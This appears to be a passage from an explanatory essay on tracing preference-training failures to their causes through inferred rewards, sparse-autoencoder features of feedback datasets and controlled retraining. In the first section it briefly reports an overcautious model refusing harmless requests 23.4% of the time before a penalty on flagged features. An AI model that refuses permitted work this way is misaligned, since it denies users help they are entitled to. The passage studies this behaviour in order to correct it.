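Bou and colleagues audited toxicity and helpfulness separately. They did not test the method on a model trained on several groups' preferences, and they left multi-objective settings to future work.

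### Splitting an inferred reward into features

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) infers a reward by training a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four of the base model's. The essay example shows why this works. Training raised the probability of the blunt comment from 20% to 43% and lowered that of the gentle one from 80% to 57%. Suppose the network receives one blunt and one gentle comment, one from each model. The relative probability that the trained model wrote the blunt one is 0.43 × 0.80 = 0.34, against 0.57 × 0.20 = 0.11 for the gentle one. The odds therefore favor the blunt comment by 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.1, the original reward gap.

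Beigi and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The correlation was lowest for ArmoRM, which combines 19 ratings with weights that depend on the prompt. Mixed objectives may be harder to recover, but this is only one case. GPT-4 preferred the models retrained on the inferred rewards to the originals in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

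The researchers then split the inferred reward into readable parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's many internal numbers as a few active features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable idea. To find the features behind a known fault, they measured each feature's average contribution to the reward on 100 to 500 faulty responses and flagged those more than two standard deviations above their usual contribution. For a model that wrote too much, they flagged 22 features, which they grouped into elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For an overcautious model, retraining with a penalty on the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

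An evaluator could try the same procedure with responses that older users disliked. Covering HUMAINE's 22 groups would take 2,200 to 11,000 labelled examples and would find the causes of only those failures that someone had already noticed. Whether the procedure would work for groups is unknown, because none of the five reward models separated the preferences of different users.

### What separate feedback datasets reward

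An evaluator who has the training data can also look for the cause there. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turn each response in a comparison into an embedding, subtract one embedding from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder learns 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model reads five examples of each feature and names it. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

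| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of being chosen, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
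| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainable options | −34 |

Some of these preferences conflict. Reddit users like informality and jokes, while PRISM's participants and Anthropic's annotators dislike them. Developers often train on several such datasets together. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes one common mix, which contains 93,301 comparisons from Reddit and 115,396 from Anthropic's helpfulness data. If older users complain about a flippant tone, an evaluator could check whether the Reddit data caused it.

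Two datasets can show conflicting preferences even when people don't disagree, since the same person may enjoy a joke on Reddit but not from a chatbot. The features found in a dataset also depend on how researchers generated its responses. PRISM used 21 models, so its responses differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted one model for responses with diverse values, so its responses differ more in content.

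*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) summarises a dataset as written principles instead of features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds readable features into the reward model itself.

### What preference training promoted

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, examined what changes inside a model during preference training. They froze two Gemma-2 models and trained a small adapter that could change their behaviour only by turning sparse-autoencoder features up or down at one layer. They then used an automatic classifier to identify style features, which concern formatting and punctuation, and alignment features, which concern ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty.

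| Measure | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Change in style features' share of active features | +155% | +256% |
| Change in alignment features' share | −44% | −54% |
| Training loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss after disabling its changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss after disabling its changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |

A lower loss means the model fits the preference data better. Disabling the style changes raised the loss much more than disabling the alignment changes did, which is good evidence that the adapter relied mainly on style.

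The evidence that training suppressed honesty is weaker. In the smaller model, style features grew from 19% to 50% of all active features, which by itself would cut the share of everything else by 37%. This growth therefore explains most of the 44% fall in the share of alignment features. In the larger model, the growth in style features explains a fall of 34%, but the share of alignment features fell by 54%, which suggests some suppression.

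The preference labels came from ArmoRM, not people, so the adapter may have learned to produce the formatting that ArmoRM scores highly. The adapter also badly damaged both models. The larger model's win rate on a general chat test fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero. An ordinary fine-tuned version kept its mathematical ability, so the adapter may change the model differently from ordinary training.

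### Labels, correlated features and averages

A language model usually writes the feature names, and the names can be poor descriptions. Movva and colleagues had a second language model read each name and decide which response in a pair showed more of that feature. They kept a name if these decisions correlated with the feature at a statistically significant level over 300 new pairs. After the correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, so a name can pass while accounting for only 3% of the feature's variation. Three outside researchers found all 47 of the features they reviewed interpretable, but a name can be easy to understand and still be wrong. Movva and colleagues treat the names as a starting point and recommend reading examples.

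Ferrao and colleagues compared their automatic categories with human ones and got correlations between 0.45 and 0.76. *SparseRM* (2025) classified only four of the ten strongest features behind a preference for truthful answers as directly about judging whether a statement is correct. Retraining the autoencoder may not produce the same features, a problem that *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines.

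An accurately named feature may not be the cause of people's choices if it usually occurs with another feature. Suppose warm answers nearly always contain emojis. People may have chosen these answers for their warmth while the model learned to add emojis. Movva and colleagues note more generally that a model can learn a feature that doesn't cause people's choices. If only 50 of 1,000 comparisons vary warmth or emojis without the other, any estimate of their separate effects depends on those 50, so the evaluator should write more responses with only one of the two features.

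An average can also hide opposing preferences. In Community Alignment, saying that the answer depends on the user's own preferences changed a response's chance of being chosen by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant. Annotators may not care about this, or it may raise the chance by 20 points for half of them and lower it by 18 for the other half. To find out which, the evaluator has to estimate the effect separately for each group.

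Movva and colleagues report that giving each Community Alignment annotator personal weights on a few subjective features improved predictions, even with few examples per person. Reward Basis Decomposition had found no such benefit on the same dataset. Restricting the personal weights to a few features may explain the difference, but the methods differ in other ways.

### Retraining with one ingredient changed

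The strongest evidence for what caused a failure comes from retraining the model with only the suspected cause changed, as Zhang and colleagues did when they varied the share of validation-seeking users. To test whether a shortage of older annotators caused the drop in satisfaction, a developer could replace some younger people's comparisons with older people's judgments of the same responses. Adding older people's data instead would also change the amount of data and perhaps the topics.

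Movva and colleagues relabelled harmful examples from Chatbot Arena in which voters had preferred an answer to a refusal. This improved safety on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 37% without lowering overall performance. The result is good evidence that those votes had made the reward model less safe.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of each dataset, leaving out different users each time, so they could compare its predictions for each user's choices with and without that user's data. On PRISM, the models had learned to recognise the style of particular chatbots and to favour the popular ones. The models did badly on unseen comparisons in which someone preferred a response from an unpopular chatbot. A group that often prefers such responses would therefore get poor predictions, whatever its members' reasons.

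The main drawback is the number of training runs it requires, because runs with identical settings can produce different results. If a group's satisfaction varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point effect 80% of the time takes about 16 runs with the change and 16 without it. A 10-point effect takes about a quarter as many.

Developers can save money by retraining only the reward model or by using a smaller policy, but results from a smaller model don't always hold for a larger one. When Ferrao and colleagues retrained their adapters without access to style features, truthfulness scores rose in both the smaller and the larger model. Mathematics accuracy rose from 0% to 18.6% in the larger model but fell from 7.1% to 2.0% in the smaller one.

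### Predicting results on new prompts

An evaluator can usually find an explanation that fits results already collected, so a fairer test is to predict new ones. The evaluator should choose prompts for which the rival explanations lead to different predictions, and write those predictions down first. For the older users, the evaluator could collect the trained model's answers to new prompts and prepare two edited versions of each, one shorter and one with the safety warnings removed but the length kept the same. If length caused the drop, ratings should recover for the shorter version. If the safety objective caused it by adding warnings, ratings should recover for the version without warnings. If neither version helps, the model may be choosing content that older people don't want, and a shortage of data from them becomes a more likely cause.

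It also helps to measure how much an explanation leaves out. Using only their readable features, Movva and colleagues predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary reward model. The features capture about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The missing third could include whatever matters most to a small group, so the evaluator should check predictions within each group.

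Accurate predictions about existing responses may not hold once training changes what the model writes. In Bou and colleagues' experiments, a reward inferred in a single round was about as accurate on test pairs as one inferred over five (76% and 75%). But only the single-round reward led a model to write fragments. The test pairs contained only text from the original base and trained models, so accuracy on them didn't measure how the reward would score fragments that neither had written. Before using an explanation to justify a change in training, a developer should try the change on a small scale and have members of the affected group judge the new responses.
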